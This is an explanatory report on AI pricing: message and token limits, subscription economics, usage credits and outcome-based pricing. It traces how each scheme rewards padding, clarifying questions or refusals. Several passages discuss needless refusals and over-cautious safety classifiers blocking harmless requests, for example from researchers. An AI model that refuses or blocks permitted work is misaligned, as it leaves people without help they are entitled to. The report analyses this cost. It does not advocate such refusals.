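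Under this kind of limit, a 2,000-word answer and a one-word answer each use one message, so the company bears the whole cost of padding. OpenAI's guide lists no exception for refusals, so a needless refusal also uses one message, and the user needs another to rephrase the request. Losing one message out of 160 hardly matters, but losing one out of 10 uses up half an hour's share of the Thinking allowance.

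A message limit makes even sensible clarifying questions look bad. If the model asks what the user meant, the task takes two messages. If it guesses, the task takes one message if the guess is right and two if the user has to correct it once. On message count alone, the user does at least as well when the model guesses. The provider's interest is different, because a 20-token question costs it much less than a 1,000-token guess that may be useless.

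### Limits counted in tokens

Anthropic and OpenAI limit coding and other long tasks by how much work the model does. Anthropic sets one limit for each five-hour session and another for each week. How fast a subscriber uses them up depends on the model, the features used, the effort level, and the length and complexity of the conversation.

Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, describe a subscription plan as a hidden stock of credits. The number of credits a token uses depends on the type of token and the model, and the company can change it without telling anyone. The subscriber sees only a meter that runs from 0 to 100%.

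A long answer moves the meter more than a short one, and it moves the meter again at later turns, when the model rereads it. A refusal or a clarifying question adds few output tokens, but the model still has to read the conversation before writing it. The effect of one message can vary widely. OpenAI's *Managing usage with GPT-6 Astra in Work and Codex* estimates that a Plus subscriber can send between 5 and 45 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Astra, so a single message could use anywhere from 2% to 20% of the allowance. (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and Work handles longer office tasks.)

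OpenAI also warns that a task can use up some of a user's allowance even if the software makes a mistake or doesn't finish. Its support staff can't investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit early. However, OpenAI's *Using Credits for Flexible Usage in ChatGPT (Personal plans)* says that automatic safety reviews in Work and Codex are free and don't count towards the limits.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that when a safety check triggers a fallback from a Fable model, the app stays on an Opus model until the user switches back. Fable uses up the weekly limit faster than other Claude models, so a mistaken block can make a subscriber's allowance last longer while giving them a less capable model. The safety checks also read memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause the switch.

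### Limits counted in dollar credits

OpenAI sells credits to subscribers who have used up their plan's allowance, and the credits are spent by the token. In OpenAI's tools for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, GPT-6 Astra costs 250 credits per million input tokens, 25 per million cached tokens and 1,250 per million output tokens. A million output tokens cost $50 through the API, so a credit is worth 4 cents at API prices.

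Suppose a conversation about a spreadsheet has reached 50,000 tokens, all of them cached. The next reply would cost this much, leaving out reasoning:

| Reply | Output tokens | Credits | Value at API prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusal | 50 | 1.31 | 5.3 cents |
| Clarifying question | 50 | 1.31 | 5.3 cents |
| Answer of the right length | 300 | 1.63 | 6.5 cents |
| Padded answer | 450 | 1.81 | 7.3 cents |

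The refusal costs about 80% as much as a proper answer because most of the money is spent on processing the conversation. Padding adds less than a cent to the cost.

For the same reason, a clarifying question is a better bargain early in a conversation. Suppose the full answer needs 1,000 tokens and a wrong guess means writing it again. At the start, when there is almost nothing to read, asking saves credits if the guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. After 50,000 tokens, asking means an extra reading of the whole conversation, and the figure rises to about 52%. (Neither figure counts the time the user would spend discovering the mistake.)

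### How much use a subscription buys

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies the economics of computing, has tested how much use the main subscriptions allow. Its figures are outside estimates and depend heavily on the kind of work the testers chose.

The firm bought one of each OpenAI and Anthropic plan, ran long coding tasks until it reached the weekly limits, and worked out what the tokens would have cost through the API. It published its estimates in June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* reports a monthly maximum of about $8,000 in tokens at API prices for Anthropic's $200 plan and $14,000 for OpenAI's. Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'* notes that the rule of thumb had been $2,000.

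The companies can offer this much because most subscribers use far less. The Chinese technology writer 科技刀哥 (2026), in *OpenAI和Anthropic的订阅模式正在暴露出尖锐的成本压力*, gives SemiAnalysis's estimates of the average use at which each plan stops making money. They imply the maximum values for the cheaper plans in this table:

| Plan | Monthly price | Maximum use at API prices | Company breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|
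| Claude Pro | $20 | about $400 | 20% of the limit |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | about $2,000 | 20% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | about $8,000 | 10% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | about $700 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | about $3,500 | 11.4% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | about $14,000 | 5.7% |

The last column depends on SemiAnalysis's assumption, quoted in PulseAugur's *AI subscription plans more generous than believed, analysis finds*, that both companies make a 75% gross margin on API sales. At that margin, $8,000 of use costs $2,000 to serve, so a $200 fee covers 10% of that cost. At the 42% margin implied by Sacra's figures, the fee would cover about 4%.

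In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison counted the tokens he used in 30 days on two $100 subscriptions, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Those tokens would have cost $2,180 through the API. On SemiAnalysis's assumption, the companies spent about $545 to serve a customer who paid them $200. Willison claims to be only a moderately heavy user.

In October, Megalaa and colleagues used a more precise method. They repeatedly sent requests that used mostly one kind of token, such as output, and watched how far the meter moved, to estimate the hidden rate at which it counted each kind of token on each model. By then the order of the two companies had reversed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that they found a $200 Claude plan used with Opus 5.5 bought about five times as much usage, at API prices, as a $200 ChatGPT plan used with GPT-6.1 Sol.

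OpenAI had recently halved the allowance on its $200 plan, but that alone would have reduced the $14,000 only to $7,000. The models and their prices had changed as well. If a company halves its API price and keeps its subscription limits the same, the plan's value by this measure halves, although subscribers can do as much work as before. The fivefold gap is between discounts from two different price lists, so it doesn't show that a Claude subscriber gets five times as much done.

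Megalaa and colleagues also estimate that subscriptions bring in about 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up more than 40% of the computing it uses to serve customers. On those figures, Anthropic earns about six times as much per unit of computing from its other customers. This gives it a strong reason to limit how much subscribers use when capacity is short, but it also has a reason to keep them, because cheap plans attract customers and work as advertising.

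### The move towards usage charges

Software agents made these discounts much more expensive. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) points out that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can make thousands of requests. In May 2026, Anthropic put outside agent tools, such as OpenClaw, on a separate monthly credit. Some subscribers replied they were switching to Codex, and OpenAI offered new business customers two months of Codex free.

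GitHub went further with its coding assistant, Copilot. It had charged by the request, so a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same. GitHub (2026) said that it had absorbed much of the cost of long sessions and that this was "no longer sustainable". On June 1 it replaced requests with credits, which users spend on input, cached and output tokens at each model's API price.

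The monthly fees stayed the same. Copilot Pro costs $10 and now includes $10 of credits, and Pro+ costs $39 and includes $39 of credits. Suggestions that complete a line of code as the programmer types remain free. But GitHub no longer lets people continue on a cheaper model after they run out, so they have to buy more credits or wait for the next month. Annual subscribers kept the old system until their plans ran out, though GitHub increased how many requests its models use up.

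How far $10 goes depends on the work. In Anthropic's sample bill from earlier, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 62.5 cents of tokens without caching, so $10 would buy 16 hours. But TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026) quotes a Copilot subscriber who spent a whole month's allowance, and almost $8 more, on two answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 at its maximum reasoning setting. TokenPlans collects posts from online forums and warns that they aren't a survey. Still, the complaint illustrates how charging by tokens instead of requests shifts the cost of long reasoning to the user.

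It also changes what the provider gains from a long answer, depending on how much the subscriber uses. Take two people on the $39 plan, and suppose all answers become 10% longer:

| | Light user | Heavy user |
|---|---|---|
| Credits used before | $20 | $60 |
| Credits used after | $22 | $66 |
| Extra payment before | nothing | $21 |
| Extra payment after | nothing | $27 |

For light users, the plan still works like a flat subscription, and GitHub bears the cost of the extra tokens. Heavy users pay for all of their extra tokens, including those generated early in the month, because these use up the credits sooner. For users who always exceed the allowance and buy more, the subscription is metered pricing with a minimum payment.

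### What happened to the Fable 5 plan

Anthropic had planned to remove Claude Fable 5, its best public model, from subscriptions. After the model returned on July 1, subscribers could use up to half of their weekly limit on it. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, reported that from July 8 they would have to pay for each use instead.

On July 12, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had extended access again, to July 19, and had kept the weekly limits in Claude Code 50% higher until the same date. Anthropic originally said it wanted to see how much demand there was, and how much computing capacity it would have, before promising subscribers cheap access.

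Then Anthropic dropped part of the plan. *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its announcement that from July 20 the $100 and $200 Max plans, and premium seats on business Team plans, would include Fable 5 for up to half of their limits. Subscribers on the $20 Pro plan and standard Team seats would get a one-time credit of $100, then pay for the model with usage credits. Willison attributed the reversal mainly to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because few people would pay $100 or more a month for a subscription without the company's best model.

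Subscribers who kept access to Fable 5 could use it less, because the temporary higher limits ended on the same day. This cut regular limits by a third, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*. If a normal week's allowance is 100 units, a Max subscriber could use 75 of the temporary 150 units on Fable 5 before the change and 50 of 100 after it.

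At Fable 5's API prices, the $100 credit would cover 500 requests of 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens each. Someone who asks occasional questions might take months to use them, but an agent could use them up in a day.

The same division applies to the later models, Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* says that Max and Ultra subscribers can use all three Fable models for up to half of their weekly limits, while Pro subscribers pay for every token. Pro subscribers therefore have the same interest in short answers as other customers who pay by the token. They also pay for some blocked requests, under the same rules as API customers.

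OpenAI removed five-hour limits on Work and Codex for Plus subscribers after the release of GPT-5.6, then restored them in August, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT Plus users have annoying limits to slow them down once again* (2026). It also sells instant resets to people who run out, and OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* says it generally doesn't refund them. Selling resets weakens a company's incentive to save a subscriber's tokens, because it can earn money when that subscriber runs out early.

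But in the same month, OpenAI removed the limit on ordinary text chats for people on its free plan and its $8 Go plan. Charging by use has spread mainly to agents and the most powerful models. Ordinary conversation with a small model now costs so little to provide that companies can offer it for free.

### Free chats and advertising

Free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. OpenAI pays for their chats partly with ads, which also appear on the Go plan. For example, a question about Caesar salad might bring up an ad for a dressing in a separate section below the answer (Engadget, *ChatGPT*, 2026).

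A provider that earns money from advertisements gains more from extra messages than from extra words. OpenAI's credit rates imply an API price of $1.20 per million output tokens for Luna, so adding 150 tokens of padding to each of a thousand answers would cost at most 18 cents. If an advertisement earned half a cent, one more message with an advertisement would pay for the padding on about 28 answers.

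Advertising gives the provider a reason to keep the conversation going. A model could end each answer by offering to say more, or ask a question it doesn't need answered. A needless refusal may end the visit. Showing the advertisement in a separate section keeps it out of the answer but doesn't remove this incentive. OpenAI says it doesn't show advertisements in conversations on sensitive subjects such as a user's health, so the incentive is weaker there.

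The cost of free and flat-rate chats also came up in April 2025, when a user on X wondered how much money OpenAI had lost in electricity costs from people saying "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know". He gave no calculation and was probably joking.

The amount isn't absurd, though. If answering a "thank you" cost a tenth of a cent, $20 million would pay for 20 billion replies, or about nine days of traffic at the 2.2 billion requests a day that Alavi and colleagues assumed. In their experiment, questions containing "please" got slightly shorter answers, which would save a flat-rate provider money. A separate "thank you", however, makes the model reply again, and under a message limit it also uses up one of the user's messages.

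### Doctors paid by the service or by the patient

Health economists have studied a similar difference in how doctors are paid for decades. Some doctors earn a fee for each service, like an AI provider that charges by the token. Others receive a fixed sum for each patient, like an AI provider that sells subscriptions.

In *How Payment Systems Affect Physicians' Provision Behaviour* (2011), Hennig-Schmidt, Selten and Wiesen had medical students decide how much treatment to give imaginary patients. The value of the treatment went to real patients through a charity, so a poor decision meant less help for them. Students paid per service gave too much treatment on average, and those paid a fixed sum per patient gave too little.

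Evidence from real care is consistent with this. In the 1970s, the RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned people in Seattle either to free care from doctors who charged for each service or to a health plan that received a fixed sum per member. Manning and colleagues reported in 1984 that members of the fixed-sum plan had about 40% fewer hospital admissions but saw doctors about as often. Some of the avoided admissions may have been unnecessary, so this figure doesn't show that the plan withheld needed care.

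A language model normally isn't told how a user pays, so it can't vary its answers by payment method the way a doctor can vary treatment. A company that wanted to skimp on service to subscribers would have to use different settings, instructions or models for them, and much of that would be visible.

### Have flat fees made answers worse?

Subscribers often suspect that a company has secretly made a model worse to save money. TokenPlans quotes a subscriber to the Chinese company Z.ai who had trouble with its model for almost a week and found it unsuitable for unsupervised work. It quotes another who measured about 30 tokens per second from a new model, compared with 100 from an earlier one. Heavy demand could also explain slow answers, and a software fault or harder tasks could explain a bad week.

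Company documents are better evidence, and they show that providers do save computing on some subscribers. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's default reasoning time for Plus subscribers from "Extended" to "Standard", according to its guide from June. OpenAI presented this as a balance between speed and intelligence. Subscribers could change it back, but many people never touch such settings. If the new default used a third fewer reasoning tokens, it would save the $6 a month in the example at the start of this section.

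According to the same guide, the model's quick mode could take into account 16,000 tokens of text on the free plan, 32,000 on Plus and 128,000 on the more expensive Pro plan. A 60,000-token report would fit only within Pro's limit, so someone with a cheaper plan might get an answer based on only part of it.

Providers also move people to cheaper models when they reach a limit. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT automatically switches subscribers on the $200 plan to GPT-5.6 at medium effort when they use up their weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance. These practices can make answers worse, but they are all public, unlike secretly shortening the answers of a model the subscriber has chosen.

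There is little evidence that companies shorten subscribers' answers to save money. ChatGPT was wordy even when it was free, and SemiAnalysis's tests measure how much usage a plan allows, not the quality of the answers. Tightening usage limits is also a better way to save. Shorter answers would annoy every subscriber, including the light users who bring in the profit, while tighter limits mainly affect the heavy users who cause the losses. A company can also tighten limits quietly. Anthropic says it may adjust usage limits at its discretion, and OpenAI's pricing page no longer lists how much more usage each plan allows than the one below it.

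Comparing a subscription with a pay-per-token service, suggested earlier as a way to detect padding, would also detect skimping. This is fairly easy with coding tools, because token counts are available for subscription use too, as Willison's calculation shows. If the model used fewer tokens on the subscription, that would suggest the company was saving computing power, and if it also completed fewer tasks, that would show the saving did harm.

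## How users cut the cost, and what they lose

Customers can cut their bills themselves by asking for shorter answers, limiting the model's reasoning, describing the task better, reusing cached text or sending work to a cheaper model. Some of these measures halve a bill and others save almost nothing, depending on what the customer was paying for.

### Asking for shorter answers

The simplest way to cut the cost is to add a line to the prompt such as "Answer in two sentences." *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) reports that an instruction to be brief cut the output of three small open models by an average of 45.3%, ranging from 17.5% for Mistral-7B to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-3B. Larger models may follow such instructions better. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), larger models shortened their median answer from 197 tokens to 78, while small models shortened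 theirs by only 15%. At $40 per million output tokens, the larger models' reduction saves $4,760 per million answers.

*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) measured how both token use and cost changed when models were told to answer in "caveman" style, without words such as "the" and "of". Costs fell by 29% to 58% on three of the four commercial models tested. The fourth, GPT-5.4, became cheaper on only two of five tests, because most of its billed output is hidden reasoning. Many of the test questions needed only a letter or a yes or no, so the savings on a long report would probably be smaller.

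Brevity instructions can also remove useful caveats. *Long Live the Librarian!* (2026) reproduces a caveman prompt that lists hedging, filler and pleasantries as things to drop. A model that followed it could shorten "That should work for one or two coats, but I can't tell how thick yours is" to "Works."

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* offers developers a prompt that makes the model stop less often to ask for approval. It includes the instruction "Do not introduce unsolicited warnings, disclaimers", which applies when the risk is only hypothetical. That could remove the boilerplate from the window-frame answer, but also the warning about lead paint, since the user never asked about lead and the model doesn't know the age of the house. A developer could instead ask the model to leave out general warnings but mention anything that might change what the user should do.

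### Describing the task better

A longer request can lead to a smaller bill. Smékal (2026), in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, gave a coding agent five real software bugs to fix, using the model Kimi K3. For each bug, Smékal prepared eleven descriptions:

- a full specification in eight parts, including a user story (what the user wants and why), examples of correct behaviour, requirements and edge cases
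- seven versions that each left out one part, or in one case the user story together with its examples
- two short versions, one with little more than the user story and the other with the requirements and success criteria
- the raw output of the failing tests.

The agent tried every description 15 times at each of three effort levels (low, high and max). The total of 2,700 runs includes those with a twelfth prompt, which gave away the solution as a check. The table compares the shortened specifications with the full one. A turn is one step in which the agent reads the situation and acts.

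| What the agent received | Cost | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| User story only | +29.7% | +16.4% |
| Requirements and success criteria only | +26.4% | +16.0% |
| Everything except the examples | +11.6% | +7.0% |
| Everything except the user story and examples | +10.3% | +7.3% |
| Everything except one other part | −5.4% to −2.4% | −1.6% to −0.4% |

Only the first of these cost differences is clearly more than chance, and its plausible range is wide, from 5% to 59%. It also varied by bug, from 13% to 115%. The agent solved four of the bugs at least 98% of the time and the fifth 86.3% of the time, and no missing part measurably changed its success rate. When it had less information, it mostly spent more money finding things out.

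Writing a full specification by hand just to save tokens is rarely worth the time. On a run that costs 56 cents, the average at max effort, a full specification instead of a bare user story would save about 13 cents, which pays for 15 seconds of an employee's time at $30 an hour. Smékal instead had an AI model draft the specifications and then edited them. Pasting in the failing test output takes seconds, and at low effort it was the cheapest of the eleven descriptions for four of the five bugs. For one bug, though, the agent solved only 47% of the low-effort runs from the test output, compared with 99% at the higher levels.

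Some instructions waste money even when the task is well described. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens when told to develop several approaches, compare them and choose the best, with no reliable gain in success. Stating the scope, asking for the smallest sufficient change and saying when to stop had no measurable cost, and led one model to use fewer reasoning tokens.

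### Why brevity often saves little

A brevity instruction mostly affects the text that the user sees, which is a small part of an agent's work. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, broke down the bills for 2,848 runs of Claude Code. Their results differ sharply from Smékal's:

| Share of the bill | Smékal, Kimi K3 | Weinberger and Hozez, Claude |
|---|---|---|
| New input, including storing it in the cache | 13.4% | 45.6% |
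| Input read from the cache | 35.5% | 35.4% |
| Output | 51.1% | 10.4% |
| Unexplained | none | 8.7% |

In Smékal's runs, output made up only 2.7% of the tokens but half the cost, so halving all of it would save about a quarter of the bill. On the Claude bills, halving the measured output would save about 5%. The average Claude run had only about 715 output tokens, compared with 117,000 tokens read from the cache.

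Even these figures overstate what a brevity instruction can do, because an agent's output includes reasoning and commands as well as prose. Weinberger and Hozez found that the conversation between user and agent accounted for 0.5% of costs. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions, which the user can't shorten, accounted for 74.7%.

Shortening the input instead can raise the total cost, even though input accounts for so much of it. Weinberger and Hozez tested tools that compress what an agent reads, such as search results and test logs. The most aggressive tool removed 38.4% of this text but raised the average cost by 6.8%. Agents that lacked something they needed could search again or take other extra steps, and they reread the whole conversation at each step.

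Adeyemi and colleagues saw a similar effect with ordinary questions. When they removed the small words from a question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer answers, which raised the cost by 15.4% for GPT-5.4 and 5.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Effort settings and output caps

Turning down the effort setting saves much more than asking for brevity, because it reduces the reasoning. Smékal's runs cost an average of 56.1 cents at max effort and 11.7 cents at low effort, or 79% less.

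Anthropic's *Effort* lists five effort levels and notes that max often gives only a small gain over the level below it. At low effort and with long instructions, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, suggests raising the effort after a mistake if the agent skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and choosing a stronger model if it had all the information, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong.

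On Claude Fable 5.2, the effort setting barely changes how long replies are, so it can't replace a length instruction. OpenAI has a separate verbosity setting for length, and *Class ResponseTextConfig* lists its values as low, medium and high.

An output cap is cruder, because the model stops when it reaches the limit, even in the middle of a sentence or, as noted earlier, before it has begun its answer. If a warning comes at the end of the answer, the cap removes it first. *Say Less, Mean Better* also stopped answers early, but only after checking that they were complete. Without that check, 17.3% of the answers were cut short.

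A tight limit can waste money, as it did in Smékal's experiment. The agent at first had to stop after 60 turns, and 112 runs reached that limit. When Smékal reran them with a limit of 120 turns, 108 succeeded. The first limit had therefore saved the cost of the later turns but wasted the money spent on the first 60. A cap works better when it is set well above what the work normally needs, as protection against a runaway task. Smékal also capped spending at $4 per run, more than three times the median cost of the most expensive bug.

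### Caching

Prompt caching lowers the cost without shortening or changing the answer. Suppose an agent reads a document on its first turn and then rereads it 3.5 times, roughly the average that Weinberger and Hozez found. Without a cache, the customer pays 4.5 times the input price of the document. With a cache, at Anthropic's usual rates, the customer pays 1.6 times that price, which is 64% less.

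Caching discourages customers from changing their setup, because switching models or editing the start of the prompt can mean processing the conversation again. On Fable 5.2, reading 100,000 tokens costs 2 cents from the cache and 80 cents at the normal input price. Changing the effort level for a whole request can also mean reprocessing the conversation, though Anthropic and OpenAI now let developers change it partway through a conversation on their newer models without losing the cache.

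### Cheaper models and other providers

Many requests don't need the best model. A router is a small program that reads each request and picks a model for it. Agarwal and colleagues trained one, Switchcraft, to choose among eight models for requests that require outside software. It got 78.3% of them right, compared with 75.6% for the best single model, and cost 59% less. That saves $3,875 per million requests, so the $2,300 they spent preparing its training data would pay for itself after about 600,000 requests.

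Switchcraft still sent 6.6% of requests to a model that failed when another would have succeeded. The best single model made more mistakes overall, but customers who route requests get errors from several models, and those errors may be harder to anticipate. In tasks such as buying shares, one wrong number can cause a mistake that is impossible to undo.

A cheap model can also do most of the work and consult a better one when it needs help. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, trained a controller to decide when a small Gemini model should ask a larger one for advice. These are the results on a test of software repairs:

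| | Tasks solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 18% | $11.48 |
| Small model with advice | 48% | $22.09 |
| Large model alone | 62% | $45.90 |

The combination cost 28% less per solved task than the small model alone and 38% less than the large one. But out of every 100 tasks, it left unsolved an average of 14 that the large model would have solved, and a person may then have to do them.

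Moving to another provider or an open-weight model can save more, but it can also raise costs. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared eight models on 500 coding tasks, and the open-weight Kimi-K2 had both the highest cost and the lowest accuracy. In Agarwal and colleagues' main test, its successor, Kimi-K2.5, got 36.4% of answers right, while GPT-5-mini got 72.3% right and cost less. But Kimi-K2.5 came fifth of the eight models on a different test, and the newer Kimi K3 fixed nearly all of Smékal's bugs. Customers should therefore test a model on a sample of their own work before switching. Those who run an open-weight model on their own hardware also have to maintain it and decide what safety checks it needs.

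### One monthly bill

Suppose a software team gives an agent 1,000 tasks a month, all described by a bare user story and run at max effort. If each costs 56.1 cents, the bill is $561. The team then makes two changes:

| | Monthly bill |
|---|---|
| Before | $561 |
| After switching to full specifications | $433 |
| After also running the 600 easiest tasks at low effort | $227 |

Together the changes save 60%. By comparison, removing all conversation would save $2.81 if it made up 0.5% of this bill, as it did in Weinberger and Hozez's breakdown.

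The $227 doesn't include the team's time. If each specification took a minute to write, the team would spend $500 of working time to save $128 in tokens. So the first change is worthwhile only if the specifications already exist, an AI model can draft them cheaply, or they improve the work in some other way.

The second change saves $205, and the team loses nothing unless the agent fails more often. If each extra failure took an employee ten minutes to sort out, 41 extra failures among the 600 tasks would cancel the saving. The team would need to track how many tasks succeed as well as how much it spends.

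### After a mistaken refusal

None of these settings helps when the model refuses a harmless request. The user can first try saying more clearly what they want and why. For example, someone whose question about "killing" a program is refused can ask how to close a frozen application. Clarifying often works when the model has misunderstood, but it is less likely to help when a classifier blocks a whole subject. Providers also can't rely much on a stated purpose, because anyone can claim to be a researcher.

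Verified access deals with that problem by checking who the user is. Anthropic has one programme for security teams and another for life sciences researchers, and both offer adjusted safeguards to people whose legitimate work is interrupted by the normal ones. The models available for cybersecurity include Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The vaccine researcher from earlier could apply and, if accepted, might stop losing requests to false positives. But applying takes time and requires giving the company information about one's work. A student or an amateur may find it harder than a laboratory to show why they need access.

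The third option is to use another model. A user who mainly asks about biology could start with Opus 5, the model that usually takes over after a block. Its tokens cost 37.5% less than Fable 5.2's, so the user would save money and avoid the interruption, but would lose the stronger model's help on hard questions.

### Who can use these measures

Developers who pay by the token have the most control. They can set effort levels and caps, arrange their prompts to use the cache, and build or buy a router. They also make these choices for their users, who may never know that an instruction has removed warnings from the answers.

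Subscribers have fewer options. Claude Code users can choose the model and the effort level, and some ChatGPT plans let users change how long the model reasons. Users of ordinary chat apps generally can't set an output cap or manage the cache. They can ask for short answers and describe the task well, but on a flat plan the savings go to the company unless the user would otherwise have reached a usage limit.

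Subscribers can cancel, or apply for verified access if their work qualifies. In Anthropic's apps, they also get fallback automatically, while developers have to set it up.

### What the companies learn from this

Companies notice when customers find a model too wordy or too hesitant. In its GPT-6 guide, OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra tends to give detailed, formatted answers and is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask questions. The guide includes prompts developers can use to change both tendencies. These help developers who read the guide, but everyone else gets the default behavior.

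Companies have a much harder time learning from customers' behaviour whether a particular piece of caution was needed. Suppose 1,000 users leave in the month after a company tightens a classifier. They might be biologists whose harmless questions the classifier blocked, or people it was right to stop, and sales figures would look the same either way. A thumbs-down on a refusal is ambiguous too, since an attacker can also give one.

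Verified access gives a company better evidence of its classifier's mistakes. If the company has checked that someone works at a vaccine laboratory, a block on that person's ordinary questions is probably a mistake, and reviewers can use such cases to correct the classifier. They would still miss the mistakes that affect students, small firms and anyone who gave up without applying.

Shortened answers are just as ambiguous, because token counts fall whether a developer has removed padding or the warning about lead paint. The company may be able to see the instruction that removed the warning, but it can't see what the reader did next. Developers who dislike needless warnings have a reason to complain, whereas a reader who sands lead paint may never realise that a warning was missing. A company that relied on complaints alone would therefore tend to remove too many warnings.

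## Charging for results instead of tokens

Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only for an agreed result. The company's income then depends on whether its answers help, which token counts and complaints don't show.

Charging by outcome is still rare. Gupta (2026) looked up the public prices of 75 AI products in September 2026 for *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*. Twenty-three published no prices, and the four that charged by outcome all handled customer service. Customer service suits this pricing better than most work because software can record whether the customer asked for more help, while no such simple record shows whether a legal memo was sound.

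### What counts as a result

Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom, answers customers' questions for other businesses. Intercom charges $0.99 for each conversation Fin resolves, according to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Businesses that run Fin with another company's support software pay $49 a month, which covers 50 resolutions, and then $0.99 for each additional one.

Intercom counts a resolution if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. With other companies' software, 24 hours of silence counts as leaving. Intercom charges at most once per conversation, as follows:

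| What happens | Charge to the business |
|---|---|
| The customer thanks Fin for the answer | $0.99 |
| The customer gets an answer and leaves without a word, even if frustrated | $0.99 |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom reverses the charge |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer doesn't reply | Free |
| Fin admits that it has no answer | Free |
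| The customer asks for a person | Usually free |
| Fin follows a procedure that the business set up to end with a person | $0.99 |

Intercom still charges if a customer asks for a person, Fin requests some details first, and the customer stops replying. Yet elsewhere on the same page, Intercom promises not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a person "at any point".

Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes Intercom as charging only when a customer confirms that the answer worked, but Intercom's own terms also allow a charge when the customer doesn't reply.

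Zendesk, a competitor, uses a stricter test. Since May 18, 2026, it has sorted its AI agents' conversations into three tiers. Those that end with a human agent are free. If the customer doesn't follow up for 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the AI agent solved the problem. Only conversations that pass count against the business's paid allowance. Zendesk runs this check, which it describes as independent, and earns money when a conversation passes.

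Gupta found no complete public rate for Zendesk. IDC's *Zendesk's Outcome-Based Pricing for AI Agents* put the price at $1.50 and up in 2025. *A practical guide to Zendesk automated resolutions in 2026*, by eesel AI, which sells a rival agent, gives $2.00 for each resolution beyond the allowance.

### One question, four replies

Suppose someone asks an online shop, "Can I return shoes I've worn once outdoors?" The shop's AI agent reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and returns policy, then does one of four things:

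- It answers at length, in 450 tokens, with the history of the policy and advice on cleaning shoes.
- It answers briefly, in 100 tokens.
- It explains in 60 tokens that it isn't sure the policy covers this case, and passes the question to a person.
- It refuses in 30 tokens.

The table gives the provider's profit in cents, assuming the customer doesn't come back after either answer. The token prices are $10 per million for input and $50 per million for output, and serving costs a fifth of the price, as in earlier examples. The 50-cent price per conversation is invented, and the price per resolution is Fin's.

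| Reply | Per token | Per conversation | Per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 5.8 | 48.6 | 97.6 |
| Brief answer | 4.4 | 48.9 | 97.9 |
| Hedge and handover | 4.2 | 48.9 | −1.1, or 97.9 under a set procedure |
| Refusal | 4.1 | 49.0 | −1.0 |

A provider paid per conversation earns almost the same from every reply, so only the risk of losing the shop's business keeps it helpful.

Charging per resolution gives the provider a strong reason to avoid needless refusals. Refusing instead of answering briefly costs the provider about 99 cents, compared with 0.3 cents under token pricing. But the provider also loses 99 cents when the refusal is right, for example when someone asks for another customer's address.

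Charging for results removes the profit on padding but does little to discourage it. The long answer costs the provider only 0.35 cents more than the brief one, so the extra text would pay for itself if it led one more customer in 280 to leave without asking for help.

A handover to an employee earns Fin's maker either nothing or 99 cents, depending on how the shop set up the agent. Six minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour cost the shop $3, compared with the 99-cent fee, so a correct answer from Fin saves the shop about $2.

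### Paying for measured quality

Economists have worked out what a payment by results should look like when the customer can't see how the provider did the work. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, start from a provider that advertises its best model and secretly answers with a cheaper one. Their remedy works like this:

1. The customer announces how much it will pay for each quality score.
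2. The customer sends a request, and the provider privately chooses a model to answer it.
3. An automatic evaluator scores the answer. For code it can run tests, and for ordinary text it can be another AI model.
4. The customer pays the amount announced for that score.

Suppose a good model costs the provider 5 cents per answer and passes the test 80% of the time, while a cheap one costs 1 cent and passes 60% of the time. At a fixed price of 10 cents, the provider earns 5 cents with the good model and 9 with the cheap one. If the customer instead pays *t* for each pass and nothing for a failure, the provider has no reason to switch to the cheap model as long as

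0.8*t* − 5 ≥ 0.6*t* − 1, which means *t* ≥ 20 cents

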